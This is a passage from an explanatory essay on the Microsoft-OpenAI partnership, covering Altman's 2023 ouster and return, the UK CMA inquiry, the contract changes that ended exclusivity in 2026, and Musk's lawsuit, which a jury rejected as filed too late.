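On Friday 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman without consulting Microsoft. Murati, by then chief technology officer, called Nadella 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Microsoft had backed Altman with $13 billion, but it had no seat on the board and could not prevent his removal.

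Over the weekend after the board fired Altman, Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary for him and his colleagues, and on Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire them. Hundreds of OpenAI employees said they would follow. Five days after the firing, the board voted to reinstate Altman. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove him, testified that he changed his mind because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

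In an interview during the crisis, Nadella said that Microsoft had "all the IP rights" and could carry on even if OpenAI disappeared. He was trying to reassure customers whose software depended on OpenAI's models, so the remark is weak evidence that the license had made OpenAI dispensable. Microsoft had the right to use OpenAI's technology but did not own it, and under the agreements then in force, its rights stopped at AGI.

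Microsoft's plans to absorb OpenAI's staff show that its rights left out much of what it needed. It estimated that hiring them would cost about $25 billion, nearly twice its total investment in OpenAI, mostly to match their pay and the stakes they had been promised. Nadella said in his deposition that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to leave for a competitor.

Still, the license strengthened Microsoft's position. Microsoft already had the models and the computers to run them, so OpenAI's employees could expect to continue their work there. No other company could have made the same offer. The offer made the employees' threat to resign practical, so the board could not keep OpenAI together after firing Altman.

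Microsoft then had a say in who joined the new board. Altman texted its executives to ask about possible members, and Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. According to GeekWire, Nadella explained that both had ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board later. This is troubling for a charity's board, because links to a company's rivals have no bearing on whether someone would serve humanity well.

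Nadella answered that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board was free to ignore them. There is some support for this, since Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called it "too risky" to let Altman's future depend on the economist Larry Summers, and Summers joined the board anyway. According to California Insider, Musk alleges that Microsoft helped to engineer a "coup". The messages show that Microsoft, at the invitation of people inside OpenAI, used its influence to help restore Altman and screen directors, which is less than a takeover but much more than an ordinary investor would expect.

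### The UK inquiry

The crisis also drew the attention of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator. The CMA invited comments on the partnership in December 2023 and announced its decision on 5 March 2025, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*. The decision is the most useful outside assessment of Microsoft's power because the regulator had to distinguish influence from control.

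British merger law recognizes three levels of control, which the law firm Macfarlanes set out in its commentary on the case. From lowest to highest, they are material influence, de facto control (control in practice), and legal control. The CMA can review a deal only if a company has reached the lowest level for the first time or moved up from one level to another.

The CMA found that Microsoft had not moved from material influence over OpenAI to de facto control, so the partnership did not qualify for a merger review. The regulator dated the material influence from 2019, before the GPT-3 license was announced. Computing's *CMA declares Microsoft-OpenAI partnership safe from merger probe* quoted the CMA's description of a "high level of material influence". The regulator also stressed that its decision did not rule out competition concerns, as National Technology News' *UK competition regulator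 drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* reported.

The decision therefore partly supports each side. The CMA disagreed with Musk if "captured" means that Microsoft could direct OpenAI. But it did find a high level of material influence, which comes close to capture in the weaker sense that OpenAI could no longer act without regard to Microsoft's interests. The CMA was applying merger law, so it had no reason to ask whether this influence harmed OpenAI's mission.

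### How exclusivity ended

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to replace its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. It needed Microsoft's consent. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI but that its approval rights over major decisions covered the change. Microsoft had strong bargaining power because a large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of the year.

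Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) put its stake at roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. The nonprofit held 26%, although its board kept control of the new company, according to testimony by its chair, Bret Taylor. Microsoft's returns no longer had a cap, and its rights to models and products, including models built after AGI, now ran through 2032. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI could develop some products with other companies.

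In the announcement, Microsoft wrote that OpenAI "is now able to release open weight models" that meet certain capability criteria. The word "now" implies that the previous contract had restricted such releases. OpenAI had already published two open-weight models in August 2025, presumably with Microsoft's agreement. By then the decision no longer seems to have been OpenAI's alone, though there is no sign that Microsoft ever blocked a release OpenAI wanted to make.

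Microsoft's license remained exclusive after this agreement and the next big deal. When OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that Microsoft "maintains its exclusive license" to OpenAI's models and products. The exclusivity lasted until 27 April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment.

| Term | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
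|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Exclusive until AGI, with rights through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Where OpenAI may sell | API on Azure only, except for US national security customers | All products on any cloud, normally on Azure first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until an expert panel verifies AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a total cap |
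| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) described the last row as part of a trade in which Microsoft gave up exclusivity and, in return, stopped sharing revenue from the OpenAI products it resold. The companies did not publish the cap on OpenAI's payments, but The Information reported that it was $38 billion.

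Exclusivity lasted five years and seven months from the GPT-3 announcement, although what it covered changed almost completely. Neither company appears to have announced a further change since April. Microsoft has lost its special position as a seller of OpenAI's models, but it still profits from them. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI generated $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft in the quarter ending 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total.

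## How critics, OpenAI and a court later judged the license

Elon Musk criticized the license within two days, but his later descriptions of it are hard to reconcile with one another. The differences mattered in court because the time limit for suing depends on when the plaintiff knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrong.

### Musk's changing account

In the February 2024 complaint in his first lawsuit, Musk treated the GPT-3 license mildly. He acknowledged that it was exclusive but noted that OpenAI had published a paper describing the model. "Most critically", he added, Microsoft had no rights to AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached it.

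Musk instead dated the breach to 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year and kept its design secret, for what he said were commercial reasons. He also alleged that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's license. His evidence was thin, since he relied on a paper in which Microsoft researchers called GPT-4 an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI, which falls short of the Charter's definition.

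On this account, the license was a safeguard because it limited what Microsoft could have. Musk worried that nobody would enforce that limit. He argued that the board formed after the November 2023 crisis would have a strong incentive to delay declaring AGI.

Musk dropped that case in June 2024 and sued again on 5 August, this time in federal court. In the new complaint, he criticized the 2020 deal much more harshly and argued that exclusive licensing was contrary to both the certificate of incorporation and the Charter.

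At the trial in April 2026, Musk took a third position. He said he had meant his 2020 post when he wrote it, but Altman had then reassured him that OpenAI was still on mission and free to release its technology, Piedmont Exedra reported. He also accepted Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 investments because they capped returns, though he made an exception for caps so high that profits were effectively unlimited. A 2019 email from Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, suggests she thought Microsoft's own cap was close to that.

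Musk could in good faith have objected to the deal, accepted Altman's reassurance and later changed his mind again. Altman's October 2020 text is consistent with that, though its assurance probably did not hold for GPT-3's weights. But timing was a problem for Musk's August 2024 complaint, because if the license itself broke OpenAI's promises, OpenAI had broken them publicly in September 2020, almost four years earlier.

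### The claims and their time limits

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the federal case in Oakland, California. Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust is property that its holder must use for a particular charitable purpose, and Musk argued that his donations of about $38 million had created one. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy replied that the donations had no conditions attached, so Musk had no trust to enforce, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

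The judge expressed doubt as early as March 2025, when she refused to block OpenAI's conversion to a more conventional company and wrote that the existence of a trust "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she still declined to dismiss the claim and sent it to a jury, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported.

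Musk made dozens of claims, but the judge sent only three to trial. Each had its own cut-off date, calculated by subtracting that claim's time limit from the filing date.

| Claim | Defendants | Filed | Time limit | Cut-off | Time from Musk's 2020 post to cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | August 2024 | 3 years | 5 August 2021 | 10 months |
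| Unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at another's expense) | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | August 2024 | 2 years | 5 August 2022 | 22 months |
| Aiding and abetting the breach of trust | Microsoft | November 2024 | 3 years | November 2021 | Almost 14 months |

A claim was too late if, before the cut-off, Musk knew or should have known that he had grounds for it. Counting from his first lawsuit would have moved the three-year cut-off for OpenAI back to February 2021, still five months after the post.

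The time limit could have ended the case without a trial if both sides had agreed on the facts. They disagreed about what Musk knew and when, as Gerrit De Vynck of The Washington Post explained in PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Musk said he had been too busy to follow OpenAI closely and had read only the first page of some documents it sent him. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, he testified that he discovered the full extent of the change only in 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion.

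### How the defence used the 2020 post

Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, built a short cross-examination around the post. He got Musk to acknowledge earlier testimony that Musk was "literal" and "said what he meant". Cohen then showed him the Twitter thread and pressed him to agree that he had understood by 24 September 2020 that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. Once Musk had confirmed the statement, Cohen ended his questioning. In his closing argument, Cohen asked the jurors to remember "one thing, the tweet", GeekWire reported.

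The post was particularly useful to Microsoft because Musk had named the company in it. Microsoft could use the post while denying that it had ever captured OpenAI, since the time limit depended on what Musk knew. The post is poor evidence about the license itself because it records only what Musk thought two days after the announcement of a contract that neither company had published.

It also had limits as evidence of what Musk knew. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that OpenAI had abandoned open source and safety after the $10 billion deal in 2023, which nobody could have known about in 2020. The defence therefore needed the jurors to see the later deals as more of what Musk had already complained about.

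### Kevin Scott's email about the donors

Musk's lawyers made a central exhibit of the March 2018 email in which Kevin Scott doubted that OpenAI's donors knew of its commercial plans. They wanted to show that Microsoft knew of the alleged breach before it invested.

Scott testified that he had been asking whether OpenAI had the right to pursue the plans it was pitching. The donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a member of Microsoft's board. According to GeekWire, Scott learned over dinner with Altman later in 2018 that Hoffman was investing in OpenAI's new for-profit company and joining the nonprofit's board.

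This is a good answer about Hoffman, but Scott had written "donors", and Hoffman's approval doesn't show whether the others approved. Scott also testified that he had not known in March 2018 whether OpenAI released its technology as open source. Musk's lawyer then showed him an earlier email from Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, who wrote that OpenAI had been sharing its work openly "per their basic tenet". Asked whether Microsoft had checked the investment against nonprofit law, Scott said he didn't know, because others had handled the legal work.

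Scott wrote his email two and a half years before the GPT-3 license, and it does not mention exclusivity. A memo from his testimony is more relevant to whether Microsoft required exclusivity in return for its investment. In June 2019 he and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve the first $1 billion. Scott warned the board that Google had pulled ahead in AI and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. He also wanted a customer that would push Azure hard enough to show what Microsoft needed to build. Both reasons for investing would have applied even without an exclusive license, so the memo somewhat weakens the defence that OpenAI had no choice. Nadella's later fear of Microsoft becoming another IBM gives that defence some support.

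### The verdict and the appeal

At the trial, more than 20 witnesses testified over 11 days. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it.

Reports differ on why the claim against Microsoft failed. GeekWire wrote that the jury rejected it as too late, like the other claims. According to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*, it failed because nobody can be liable for aiding a breach of trust once the claim for the breach itself has failed. Either way, the jury did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI do anything wrong.

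Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reported that the jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, acknowledged that the verdict left the question of the mission open.

The evidence doesn't establish that Musk's post about GPT-3 lost him the case. None of the jurors had explained the verdict when *Elon Musk said Sam Altman 'stole' a non-profit* (2026) appeared. According to that article, the jurors had to decide whether Musk should have realized, before 5 August 2021, that OpenAI was setting up a for-profit arm or using its money and staff for something other than its mission. The jurors could have reached the same answer without the post, because Musk had received a term sheet about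 the for-profit plans in 2018 and OpenAI had announced the company in March 2019.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality". But time limits have a serious purpose, because people spend money and make plans assuming that what they are doing is allowed. By the time Musk sued, Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI.

On 19 May Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Molo said he would ask permission to appeal before the court dealt with the remaining claims. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. If Musk wins, there would probably be further proceedings in Oakland, because the appeal is about timing.

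Even a full verdict might have resolved little about the license, because the jury would have had to decide whether Musk's donations created a trust and whether the defendants breached it. The license would have been one of hundreds of exhibits.

### A rich nonprofit with no staff

The trial produced evidence on whether the nonprofit still served a public purpose. Molo argued that OpenAI had turned it into a "shell" after 2019 by moving its employees and intellectual property into the company. Testimony that the nonprofit had no full-time employees for years supported his argument. The boards of the nonprofit and the company also differ by only one person, according to Piedmont Exedra.

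The defence responded by pointing to the nonprofit's wealth, which it put at about $200 billion. That figure is plausible, since a 26% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $220 billion at the $852 billion valuation given in The Next Web. At the end of 2020, the nonprofit had total assets of $21 million.

If the nonprofit spends this money well, the commercial deals may do more for the public than donations could have. This is a strong reply to the complaint that only Microsoft benefited, but a weaker one to the complaint about power, because most of the nonprofit's wealth is in OpenAI shares. A board that depends on those shares for its charitable budget has a financial reason not to restrain the company, and a nonprofit without staff would find it hard to supervise one of the world's largest AI developers.

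### Scholars and journalists on the deal

Academic critics have focused more on power than on broken promises. In *The great Transformer*, Luitse and Denkena (2021) used GPT-3 as their main example of how companies turn language models into products. They treated the paid API and the exclusive license as parts of one strategy. Both made other organizations dependent on a model they could not inspect or reproduce, in a field where access to computing power was already unequal.

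Later events partly support the authors. Meta and BigScience, which used a French public supercomputer, released the first open models of GPT-3's size, not volunteers. This suggests that the shortage of computing power mattered more than the license, which supports the authors' wider argument more than their concern about exclusivity.

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argued in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* that publishing a model can make it easier to examine, reuse and build on. But they said this does not by itself spread power, because a few companies still control the computing power, data and development tools. If they are right, publishing GPT-3's weights would have helped researchers but left Microsoft's advantage over smaller companies mostly intact. Their argument makes the openness complaint less important, but it does not help the case for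 OpenAI, which turned to Microsoft because it needed a big company's computers.

In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao, who covered OpenAI for MIT Technology Review in these years, described the mission as so loosely worded that OpenAI could reinterpret it whenever its strategy changed. In 2015 it meant a nonprofit that shared its research, but by 2020 it meant keeping the model private and presenting the API as a way to share the benefits. Such loose wording makes it hard to settle whether the license "broke" the mission, and it also gives the public little protection.

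### Whether the deal led to Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in December 2020, about three months after the license. Several colleagues left around the same time, and together they founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. Because of the timing, many people assumed Microsoft was the reason they left.

In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei called it "false" that the group had left OpenAI because it disliked the Microsoft deal, though he said there had been many discussions about how to do the deal. He also denied that they had objected to commercialization as such, pointing out that he had helped to build and sell GPT-3. He said the disagreement was about how to develop AI carefully and whether he could trust the company's leaders to do so.

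Hao reported in her book that Amodei's group was surprised by how much of OpenAI's technology Altman had promised Microsoft in return for its investment. The group worried that these commitments would make it harder to hold back a model that turned out to be unsafe.

The two accounts are compatible if the Microsoft terms were among the things that damaged the group's trust in Altman. Amodei has an interest in his version, since Anthropic has also taken billions from large cloud companies, but he was there, while Hao relied on other people's recollections. Both accounts concern the partnership as a whole, so neither gives much reason to think that the GPT-3 license in particular caused the departures.

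### What OpenAI has reconsidered

OpenAI has defended its partnership with Microsoft many times, but it does not appear to have ever publicly reviewed the GPT-3 license or asked whether exclusivity was a mistake. Readers have to infer its views from what it did about openness and profit.

In 2022 OpenAI reportedly amended its certificate of incorporation to remove the sentence about seeking to open source its technology. If so, the sentence presumably survived the April 2020 amendment and was still in force when OpenAI licensed GPT-3. That helps critics who rely on the certificate, although the sentence was heavily qualified. The removal also suggests that OpenAI thought the sentence no longer described what it was doing.

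Altman came closest to expressing regret on 31 January 2025, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a powerful model that anyone could download. Asked whether OpenAI would publish model weights, Altman wrote that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open source strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that this change was not its highest priority. He was talking about openness in general and did not mention Microsoft.

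In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with public weights since GPT-2. The license lets anyone use them commercially, and the larger one runs on a single 80 GB processor. In 2020 there had been concern that nobody can recall a published model. OpenAI addressed this before the release by training the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell below the company's threshold for high risk. However, OpenAI kept its best models private and launched GPT-5 through its own products two days later. The release therefore differed from the 2020 decision, which concerned OpenAI's best model at the time.

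OpenAI also changed its mind about the profit cap. In a December 2024 post, it argued that investors putting in such large sums wanted ordinary shares. In a May 2025 letter to employees, Altman added that the cap had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies.

This argument has some merit, because competition should make it harder for any one company to earn the enormous profits that the cap was meant to redirect to the public. But a cap that is never reached costs investors nothing, so if they insisted on removing it, they presumably thought OpenAI might one day earn more than it allowed.
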